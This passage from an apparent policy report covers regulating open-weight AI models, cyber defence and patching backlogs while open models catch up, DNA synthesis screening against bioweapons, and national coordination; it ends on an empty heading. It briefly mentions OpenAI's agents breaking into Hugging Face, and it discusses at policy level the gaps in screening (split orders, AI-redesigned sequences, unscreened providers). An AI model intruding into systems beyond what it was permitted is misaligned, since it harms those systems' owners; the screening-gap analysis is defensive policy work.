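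If Beijing did stop the releases, Western rules would matter much more, because the best open models would come from companies such as Amazon, Meta and Mistral, which American and European governments can regulate. On Raschka's figures, the lag at release would grow from about two months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) to almost six (Ergo), although American companies might publish faster without Chinese competitors. A government can prepare by writing its thresholds and tests now, and by applying the strictest ones only while no equivalent model is available from abroad. It could also ask Beijing to agree on a shared list of abilities that neither country's developers will include in the models they publish. The draft suggests hacking could be on the list.

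### Measuring whether a rule works

A regulator should first find out what a model can do after skilled testers have spent a fixed sum trying to undo its safeguards, because counting the developers who file their paperwork would reveal little about safety. The sum should reflect the likely attacker, perhaps $10,000 for a lone criminal and $1 million for a gang. The regulator should then compare the result with the best model already available anywhere, since a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove protects nobody if an equally dangerous model is free.

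After release, the regulator needs figures that could show the rule failing.

| What to count | The rule is probably working if | It is probably failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Months until an open model from any country has the restricted ability | The wait is longer than the earlier trend predicted | The ability arrives on schedule from abroad |
| Share of capable open models with published tampering tests | It rises, including among foreign developers | Only domestic companies report them |
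| Where people download their models | Use of tested models holds steady or grows | Users move to untested foreign models |
| Harmless open models published each year | The number does not fall | Small developers stop publishing |
| Attacks in which investigators find an open model | They use older, weaker models | They use models that the rule was meant to stop |

The last row will be the hardest to fill in, because developers have no records of how downloaded models are used and attackers rarely say which model they used. The regulator should start collecting all five figures before the rule takes effect. Without that baseline, it could credit the rule with a delay that Beijing caused.

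## Strengthening cyber defence before a capability spreads

However strict the rules on published weights become, someone will probably publish a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. Defenders can use the time before that to repair software. AISI found that published models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and calls this a short window to prepare. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

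Australia's agency is more pessimistic. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that it thinks nobody can safely assume any more that attackers are many months behind the frontier, partly because researchers have reproduced many of Claude Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. If those researchers showed the models where to look, the result overstates the danger, because finding a flaw in millions of lines of code is much harder than recognising one in a short passage. Still, defenders should plan for a lag of four months rather than seven.

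In that time, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Software makers use the best closed models to find flaws in widely used programs, and repair them.
2. Organisations install the repairs, starting with machines that anyone on the internet can reach.
3. Governments and larger firms help hospitals, schools and councils that have no security staff.
4. Everyone prepares to recover, because some attacks will succeed.

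The steps overlap. A hospital can list its computers and test its backups on the first day, before anyone has found a new flaw.

### What OpenAI and the security agencies advise

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, sets out a plan for helping cyber defenders during this period. OpenAI wants governments to impose security duties on developers of frontier models, services that host and run models, companies that offer AI products, and users. It also wants governments to encourage investment in security and strengthen public institutions. OpenAI wants defenders to have advanced AI, and it wants action on decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It cites its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that stricter standards are needed.

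OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to use. The duties on hosting services would also fall on companies that run open-weight models competing with OpenAI's, though OpenAI would have to meet the same standards. Governments should therefore compare its advice with that of public agencies, which don't sell models.

The agencies put ordinary maintenance first. In May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, blamed the industry for prioritising short-term gains, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. New Zealand's agency, in *Frontier AI* (2026), calls effective security controls the best line of defence. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne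 compares buying AI tools without these basics to "deploying a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door".

OpenAI's earlier open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is closer to the agencies' view. It tells organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes worked. It also recommends cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. AISI's prices support that advice. On tasks both models always solved, it paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

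A company that writes software should start using these models immediately. Most other organisations should first find out what they own and switch on automatic updates.

### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the core of a common version of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. It also wrote 948 working attacks that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). In June an earlier OpenAI model had found just over two dozen such attacks.

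The word "patched" in that headline could mislead, because Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes the patches as prepared. Experts still have to review each one, Linux maintainers have to accept it, and machine owners have to install it. If one expert needed a day per flaw, reviewing 948 of them would take about four working years.

A project called Patch the Planet gives a clearer view of where the work gets stuck. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started it in June to help open-source projects, and its public dashboard counts each stage separately. These are the figures for 25 October, from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026):

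| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in 68 projects | 1,995 | 100% |
| Patches written | 679 | 34% |
| Patches accepted by the projects | 466 | 23% |

So after about four months, the shorter estimate of the buffer, the projects had accepted patches for less than a quarter of the findings. The eventual share should be higher, because some findings were recent and others may turn out to be harmless. But users are protected only once they install the patches.

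Working faster can also cause new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted and found 21 regressions (places where a change broke something that used to work). Sixteen broke a function, four caused trouble when programmers built or tested the software, and one slowed it down. The company, which was checking its own work, reported that none weakened a security protection. A hospital that has had one bad update will understandably test the next one for longer.

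Elsewhere, the whole process has worked. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, tested them on real equipment, and reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also describes a review of 27 software projects by two EU cyber agencies, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 findings they assessed. OpenAI chose which successes to publish, but false alarms no longer look like the main obstacle.

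The main obstacle is that people have too little time to deal with the flaws being found. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, argues in *Security Stagflation* that human reviewers cannot keep up with AI-generated reports. It blames the backlog for the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and one run by the security company HackerOne.

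President Trump's June order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of software flaws. It could help a great deal by merging duplicate reports and ranking the rest before they reach volunteer maintainers. Paying for maintainers' time would probably help more than paying for another search for flaws.

### Getting repairs onto machines

The yearly study of security breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, provides the best baseline for how quickly organisations install fixes. Its 2026 edition looks at flaws from an official American list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair had risen from 32 days to 43. These figures cover about 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

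AI was not responsible for the decline, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances (one flaw on one system) before attackers could use them, about 30% more than the year before, while the total rose from 296 million to 527 million. The share they fixed therefore fell from about 17% to 12%. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that software flaws have also become the most common way in, at 31% of the cases Verizon studied, compared with 13% for stolen passwords.

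The time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes to hours, according to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), written by Estonian officials, academics and security specialists. Attackers also increasingly exploit flaws before a patch exists, according to CIS.

Defenders therefore face two deadlines. The first is the end of the adaptation buffer, when many more attackers can find unknown flaws. The second follows each published patch, which attackers can use to work out the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did in tests on Firefox. Anyone who has not installed the patch may have only days. A wave of patches can briefly increase the danger to organisations that are slow to install them, even though it makes the software safer. Software makers can reduce that danger by installing updates automatically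 and by warning essential services before they publish.

The NCSC advises patching equipment on the edge of the network first, since attackers can reach it from the internet, and then working inwards to cloud services and internal machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends first making a full list of equipment, because nobody can patch a system they don't know they have, and adds that many flaws can wait.

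Some systems can't be patched at all. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference in June that "we can't patch everything." He recommended exposing fewer systems, dealing with old ones, and tightening control over who can log in. A hospital might, for example, disconnect an old scanner from the internet and let only one computer connect to it.

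### A worked example with 1,000 hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, which has a serious flaw, and a closed model finds it. Four to seven months later, criminals will have an open-weight model that can find it too. Verizon's figures are averages across all industries, so they only approximate those for hospitals, which may well be slower.

The 43 days must describe only the repairs that organisations finished, since they finished just 26% of them. A simple formula combines the two figures:

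exposed share = 1 − c × (1 − 2^(−t/m))

Here c is the share of hospitals that ever finish the repair, m is the median number of days they take, and t is the number of days between the patch's release and the criminals' new model. The formula assumes that half of the remaining finishers complete the repair every m days. Four months is 122 days and seven months is 213.

| Situation | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
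|---|---|---|
| Patch available on the first day, c = 26%, m = 43 | 78% | 75% |
| Same, but the patch takes two months to write | 84% | 76% |
| Same as the first row, but hospitals patch twice as fast | 75% | 74% |
| Same as the first row, but 38% of hospitals finish | 67% | 63% |

Three-quarters of the hospitals are still exposed after seven months, even though 43 days is much shorter than four months. In the first row, extending the buffer from four months to seven protects only 28 more hospitals out of 1,000. Raising the share that finish to 38%, Verizon's figure for the year before, protects about 103 more within the first four months. Lengthening the buffer therefore achieves little unless someone also gets the remaining hospitals to do the work.

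The result is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because some repairs that were unfinished when Verizon's data ended would have been finished later. Organisations had also partly repaired another 58% of the flaws and left only 16% untouched, according to Blizine (2026), which reposted a news report on the study. If each partly repaired hospital had fixed nine computers in ten, about 25% of computers would remain exposed after four months, instead of 78% of hospitals. But an intruder may need only one unrepaired computer to get in, so a hospital that leaves its internet-facing machines until last gains little from having repaired the rest.

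### Organisations with no security staff

OpenAI's *Defense Factory* reports that the company treated the search for flaws in its own systems as an emergency and assigned more than 250 people to it. The paper cautions that, even with that effort, a repair recorded as complete had not necessarily passed an independent check. By contrast, a town council may have only one IT worker, who also handles routine support.

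Cybercriminals attack American state and local governments, which an official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive called "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country".

In its April 2026 plan, OpenAI proposed reaching small infrastructure operators through intermediaries, according to TechInformed. The company has since begun a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) to train state and local defenders to use its models. MS-ISAC serves thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. Partner companies are also offering more than 35 products and services that use the models, according to OpenAI. These suit a small hospital better than direct access to a powerful model, since its existing supplier can do the work. But they leave out organisations that have no supplier, and a break-in at one supplier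 could expose all its customers.

OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in credits, access and training to help water companies, electricity grids, community banks, local governments and others, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Exame reports that the subsidised access lasts six months. If that period began with the announcement on 3 September, it will end in early March 2027. Open-weight models may match GPT-6 Astra between January and April, so the help could end just as attackers get models of similar capability. A government relying on the offer should find out now what its hospitals will use afterwards.

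Some help requires less from the people receiving it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans organisations' systems for known flaws free of charge, and nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure have signed up. Since late 2022 it has also sent more than 4,300 warnings to organisations that hackers were attacking. Both figures come from *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece in Mint by students at Yale Law School. Scans find flaws but don't fix them, so governments may also need to pay for technicians to visit organisations and make the repairs.

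The Yale students propose an emergency line that could give victims of a cyberattack monitored access to unrestricted models for perhaps 72 hours. They cite OpenCode, a maker of a programming tool, which was attacked for 48 hours in October. Its staff used frontier models to defend it until safety filters blocked their requests, and OpenAI happened to approve the company for its defenders' programme during the attack.

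The proposal makes most sense for organisations already known to CISA, because CISA could check their identity in minutes. The students hope that the penalty for lying to a federal agency would deter impostors, but that is a weak threat to a criminal abroad. A victim without technical staff would need a person on the line as well as a model.

### Preparing to recover

Some attacks will get through even if all this goes well, so organisations need to decide in advance what must keep working. Estonia has had longer than most countries to think about this, having suffered the first cyberattack on a national scale in 2007. Raieste and colleagues start by asking the government to designate a "minimum viable state", the services that must not fail. They then recommend:

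- protecting the systems that other services rely on for trust;
- setting security standards that the government can enforce;
- responding to attacks at the speed of machines, within the law;
- involving the whole country in cyber defence;
- telling the public promptly what has happened.

They accept that no country can prevent every attack, so they aim to keep attacks from being decisive. They include openness in the defence because they think a long campaign against a democracy is meant to make the country look broken to its own citizens. Two of the ten co-authors work for Nortal, a technology company that does business with governments and may gain from some of this work. However, deciding which services are essential costs little and needs no new technology.

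In October, OpenAI announced that its model had found two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, that would let a stranger take over a site. The US National Security Agency told businesses to repair them immediately or go offline, and Canada, Britain and at least seven other countries took government websites down as a precaution. A government that has identified in advance which pages people need to claim benefits or report an emergency can restore those first and offer a phone number in the meantime.

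A hospital prepares by keeping copies of its records where an intruder on the network cannot reach them, and by regularly restoring a system from those copies to check that they work. Staff should also practise admitting patients on paper. These measures help whichever flaw the attacker uses, so they are worth paying for even if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

### Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

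OpenAI says defenders have two built-in advantages. They can let AI agents search their own source code directly, and they can use frontier models while attackers are limited to open-weight ones. One repair can also protect millions of users, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Murray adds that if a model can exploit a flaw, defenders can use it to check that their patch works.

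These advantages are strongest for companies that write and update their own software. A hospital doesn't have the code inside its scanners, and attackers can read open-source code too. Defenders' lead in models lasts only until attackers get comparable ones, and OpenCode's experience shows that safety filters can temporarily remove it. Attackers may not need the best models. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says mid-tier systems already give attackers a meaningful advantage. Above all, attackers benefit from old systems and slow installation of fixes, and getting better at finding flaws doesn't solve either problem.

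Three kinds of evidence would do most to settle the question:

- *Whether flaws run out.* If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, repeated searches should find fewer. OpenAI's results on Linux went the other way, from about two dozen attacks in June to 948 in October, but it had changed the model and the method. A fair test would repair the flaws and repeat the search with the same budget.
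- *How fast each sector patches.* Defenders are gaining if the share of finished repairs rises and the median time falls below the time attackers need. Verizon's next edition should give the first comparison that includes the AI surge, and separate figures for hospitals, schools and public bodies would be more useful than the average.
- *How intruders got in.* If most used flaws that already had patches, money should go to installation. If most used unknown flaws, it should go to finding them first.

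On present evidence, makers of browsers and cloud services will probably be better off, because they control both the code and the updates. Hospitals, councils and small utilities look likely to be worse off for at least the next year. That forecast is wrong if Verizon's next report shows that these organisations are finishing many more of their repairs.

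## Guarding the physical steps to a biological weapon

A cyberattack happens on computers, so an attacker with a good enough model may need little else. Making a biological weapon also takes a living pathogen or the DNA to build one, laboratory equipment, and the practical skill to make experiments work. A government can still control some of these even when anyone can download a capable model. Sytsma's advice to guard the inputs that stay scarce therefore suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks.

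A virus is little more than a strand of genetic code in a protein coat. The code of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, and anyone can read it online. An AI model can explain the code, but someone still has to turn it into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. Price is no longer a barrier. Scientists who built the polio virus from its code in 2002 spent $300,000 on material that now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026).

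The guide comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds some of the screening tools the guide recommends. They compared more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and chose DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus needs it, and an order shows both what the buyer wants and who they are. Relatively few companies can make long, accurate strands, whereas growth medium for bacteria is simple enough that hobbyists mix their own.

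Checking DNA orders does not stop someone who already has a live pathogen. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army laboratory, who would have passed most customer checks. Order checks also miss smuggled samples, which American border agents can seize but have no standard procedure for identifying, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports.

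### Checking the order and the customer

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a DNA company like his checks an order. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Comparing sequences costs very little because good software is free. Customer checks cost more because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical order costs $70 to $210, so the human check could cost 7% to 20% of the price of a first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

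Many companies still skip the checks. A company that screens pays for it while everyone else gets most of the benefit, and it may lose orders to a company that asks no questions. Large providers have formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily, but nobody knows exactly what share of the market screens. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes global uptake as uneven, with many providers under no explicit requirement to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Some of these may screen anyway, but a provider sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to Sentinel Bio's staff at a shared office without asking any questions.

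### How much coverage is enough

IFP's guide sets a target of 80% of providers screening by 2030. In its model of a persistent attacker, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

A simplified version shows why. Let c be the share of providers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a caught order leads the police to the buyer. An attacker who picks providers at random and keeps trying eventually gets the DNA with probability:

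P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce + cer)

The table uses invented values, with e at 90%.

| Providers that screen | Police never find the buyer | They find one in ten | They find half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 44% |

Refusing an order without reporting it doesn't stop a patient attacker, who tries the next company. The formula is too pessimistic because it leaves out people who give up or never try, but it is too optimistic about an attacker who knows which companies don't screen and will succeed on the first attempt. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that do screen.

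The United States has about 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, and the EU has 11%. If both required all their companies to screen orders, only 36% of companies would be covered, plus any elsewhere that screen voluntarily. Adding China's 33% would bring the total to 69%. American companies have a larger share of worldwide sales, 55% according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), but the share of companies matters more because an attacker needs only one willing seller.

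ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends adding screening to the agenda of the two countries' AI talks. It notes that screening costs fall on DNA companies and hardly affect AI developers. That may be one reason the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found it easy to support compulsory screening in a June 2026 open letter.

### American, European and British rules

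The American government first published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration required holders of federal life sciences grants to buy DNA only from companies that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The companies only had to declare that they did.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether a new version existed. The status of the old one was also unclear. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats its requirements as cancelled, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned companies in October about the old framework's deadline on the 13th.

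The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains that people with federal life sciences funding may buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that the government's standards institute, NIST, has verified;
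- check who their customers are and report orders that raise concern;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Since few attackers will have a federal grant, it protects the public mainly if suppliers decide that screening everyone is simpler than running two systems. Some probably will. IFP describes a German provider that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad. A supplier with only private customers has much less reason to screen its orders.

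Congress could close this gap. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene-synthesis providers. The House has its own bill, which was still in committee according to the latest record in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). AEI rejects the objection that such a law would protect large companies from small ones, arguing that screening tools are cheap and many firms compete.

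European rules are less advanced. The EU's Biotech Act includes a screening requirement, and Britain named compulsory screening as a priority in 2025, but in June 2026 IFP still described both as plans. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 it spent on compulsory screening, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost because it depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent.

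### Where screening fails

A buyer can split a dangerous sequence among several companies so that each sees only a harmless-looking piece. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this criticism of the new American policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal Science. To catch split orders, companies need to compare orders without revealing their customers' research. The Senate bill would require them to support a system for doing this, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the industry has begun early work on one.

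Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening whole genes is no longer enough by itself. Short pieces are also harder to screen, because each gives the software less to recognise and up to five times as many companies make them as make whole genes.

Bench-top synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, bypass the supplier. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to check buyers, track machines that changed hands and sell special chemicals only to legitimate users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new policy also requires each new machine to run only jobs authorised by verified screening software, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that the rule does not cover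 machines already in laboratories, and that manufacturers need not buy them back. Few such machines are in use so far, so a government could probably afford to offer a trade-in now.

AI can also disguise a sequence. In an October 2025 study in Science, researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern so that their sequences no longer resembled the originals. Some of the redesigned sequences got past the screening software. Its makers sent out fixes before the study appeared, and the updated tools caught more of them. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the disguised proteins would be dangerous. In laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins, similar redesigns did not reliably keep working. For now, an attacker would find it easier to order from a company that doesn't screen at all.

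Written promises would not reveal most of these failures. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) calls for outside auditors to test both sequence and customer checks under realistic pressure. Authorised testers could use harmless sequences that the software should flag.

| Failure | Audit that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A company claims to screen but doesn't | Unannounced orders from a customer with no credentials |
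| Nobody connects split orders | Orders for the parts of one sequence from several companies |
| The software is out of date | Regular computer tests with newly redesigned sequences |
| National rules are uneven | The same order placed in several countries |
| A bench-top machine runs unauthorised jobs | Tests on new, offline and second-hand machines |
| A mandate lapses | The same audit before and after, to see whether companies stop screening |

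The auditor should tell the government which companies failed but publish only the overall rate, because publishing the names would guide attackers. The American policy makes this harder, because grant holders need to know which suppliers have a certificate, and a public list would show by omission which ones don't. NIST's duties also depend on funding from Congress.

### Automated laboratories

Robots may eventually remove the need for laboratory skill. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of ingredients for a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

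Better models could also lower the skill barrier without robots. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND read the conversations from the trial in which AI gave novices no detectable benefit overall. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Some of the novices' failures may therefore be due more to the limits of 2025's models than to the difficulty of the work.

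An automated laboratory is usually a business, however, and customers have to tell it what they want done. The operator can check them much as a DNA company does, so an attacker who no longer needs skill would still need the operator's permission. Sentinel Bio has started a programme to secure automated laboratories and contract research firms. This protection would weaken if the equipment became cheap enough for people to set up at home. Governments should attach obligations to its sale before that happens, as the United States now does for bench-top synthesisers.

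### Detection, masks and vaccines

Some attacks might still get through, and pandemics also arise naturally. The remaining defences work whatever the cause of an outbreak, but most take longer to build than an AI model takes to become widely available. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, they will have any biological ability that closed models had in November 2026 before even the American screening policy takes effect.

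Disease surveillance means looking for an outbreak before hospitals fill up, for instance by reading the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. Reading all the genetic material, instead of testing only for known viruses, can reveal a new one. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a week earlier is about a fifth of the size. If each sample cost $2,000, weekly sampling at 100 sites would cost about $10 million a year. Sampling could start within months where laboratories already had the machines, but connecting the results to officials who can act on them would take longer.

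Masks are the fastest to buy. A reusable respirator for each of 5 million essential workers would cost $150 million, assuming $30 apiece. A government could probably take delivery within the buffer if it ordered before demand rose. Respirators also protect against unidentified pathogens.

Vaccines take longest. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and the American programme alone cost more than $10 billion. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Toner suggests investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and in factories that can quickly scale up production. According to IFP's guide, such defences will probably take years even with AI's help, and if an attack came soon, the response would look much like 2020, with lockdowns until vaccines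 arrived.

A government with a short buffer should therefore order masks and expand sewage testing first, and press its DNA companies to use the free screening software without waiting for a law. It should fund vaccine capacity at the same time, though this capacity will probably come too late for the first open model that can help a novice and may be in time for later ones.

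## Putting the measures into one national strategy

Most measures against dangerous AI fall to different government offices, and several work only if another office does its part. A health ministry, for example, can order masks but usually has no power over chip exports or bank software. A national AI strategy can get these offices working to the same schedule. Many governments already have one, though most wrote it mainly to promote growth.

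### The argument for coordination

The case for a coordinating strategy rests on four claims:

1. *Many owners.* Different offices run the measures.
2. *Wasted delay.* Slowing a capability's spread achieves little unless defenders use the time.
3. *Short notice.* Once a warning arrives, there is too little time to negotiate who does what.
4. *Conflicting aims.* An economic ministry may promote what a security ministry restricts.

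If all four are true, a government should decide before any warning arrives who will act on it, who will pay, and who will settle disputes.

Responsibility for these measures is spread across many offices, as the White House's June 2026 order shows. It gave the Treasury the clearinghouse for software flaws, CISA the defence of civilian agencies, and the National Security Agency the decision on which models count as dangerous. It also required the personnel office to hire security specialists and the Attorney General to prosecute people who hack with AI. Other offices handle chip exports and DNA orders. CISA gets no extra duty when the NSA finds that a new model has crossed its threshold, so the finding won't necessarily speed up repairs.

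In the example of 1,000 hospitals, three more months of delay protected only 28 more, because most hospitals never finished the repair.

Governments also negotiate slowly. Officials had 90 days to revise the American rules on DNA orders and took 18 months, while an open-weight model may match a closed one's hacking ability in four to seven months.

A single administration can pursue conflicting aims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open weights. In June 2026 President Trump told the security agencies to adapt open-source AI for their missions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That same month officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and in July some considered barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Each decision may have had good reasons, but a hospital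 choosing a model that summer could not have predicted the next decision.

Dividing the measures among many offices does not by itself create a need for a national strategy. Fire crews, hospitals and air accident investigators all respond to a plane crash, and they manage with an emergency plan that they wrote and practised beforehand. The argument therefore supports something closer to an emergency plan than to the usual strategy document. It also depends heavily on there being little time to prepare. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to stay scarce for three years could reasonably leave the offices to sort out their roles when the time comes.

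### Money, age and central control

A common objection is that strategies lack money and authority. The June order applies only as far as Congress has provided the funds. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called the Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" that left open who had the power to carry it out. The report said CAISI should lead on AI risk across agencies and have enough money to do so. A year later, CAISI had $10 million a year and no permanent leader.

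This is a good reason to distrust a strategy without a budget, but it doesn't show that the same offices would do better without a strategy. A government can also set aside a small reserve for a named official to spend after a warning, so nobody has to ask the legislature for money during the buffer.

Strategies also become outdated quickly. The Action Plan came out nine months before Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. A plan can keep up with such changes if it ties actions to test results rather than years. If officials had written in 2025 that hospitals must start emergency repairs when any model finishes The Last Ones, the instruction would still have worked in April 2026. The tests become too easy over time, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

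The third complaint is that a strategy centralises work that local bodies do better. A hospital's technicians know better than a ministry which scanners can't go offline on a given day. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) accordingly lists measures for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government. Jackson expects accidents and misuse to recur, and argues that countries that absorb them well may gain more from AI than the country that builds the best model first.

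A central office should therefore only issue the warning, release the money and settle disputes between ministries, because these jobs need a single decision. Centralizing even these jobs is risky, because a false alarm or a delayed warning from the office would affect every hospital in the country.

### Why governments neglect resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is useful and that governments have done so little about it partly because it requires many people to act. A president may be able to restrict a model with an order to one company, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Making hospitals and power grids harder to attack requires Congress to legislate and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to send warnings to thousands of organisations.

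They think the American government has become bad at this kind of work because, over decades, it has given more and more people the power to block decisions and has added procedures to every step. Acting alone then looks like the only way to get anything done. Restrictions are also "morally satisfying" because they fall on the companies that create the risk.

As evidence, they point out that people who disagree about AI's dangers agree on transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and that even these had produced no concrete federal action. They wrote before June, when President Trump created the clearinghouse for software flaws. But he did so by executive order and left the funding to Congress, which is roughly what they would have predicted.

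Kapoor and Narayanan offer their account as a suspicion, and Britain's experience suggests that it is incomplete, because a government can have the power to act and a written plan and still fail if nobody has checked that the plan works. A British government with a majority faces far fewer obstacles than an American president. Yet in May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local organisations. When the attack came, nobody was sure at first who should lead the response.

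### The American plans and the Super Intelligence Force

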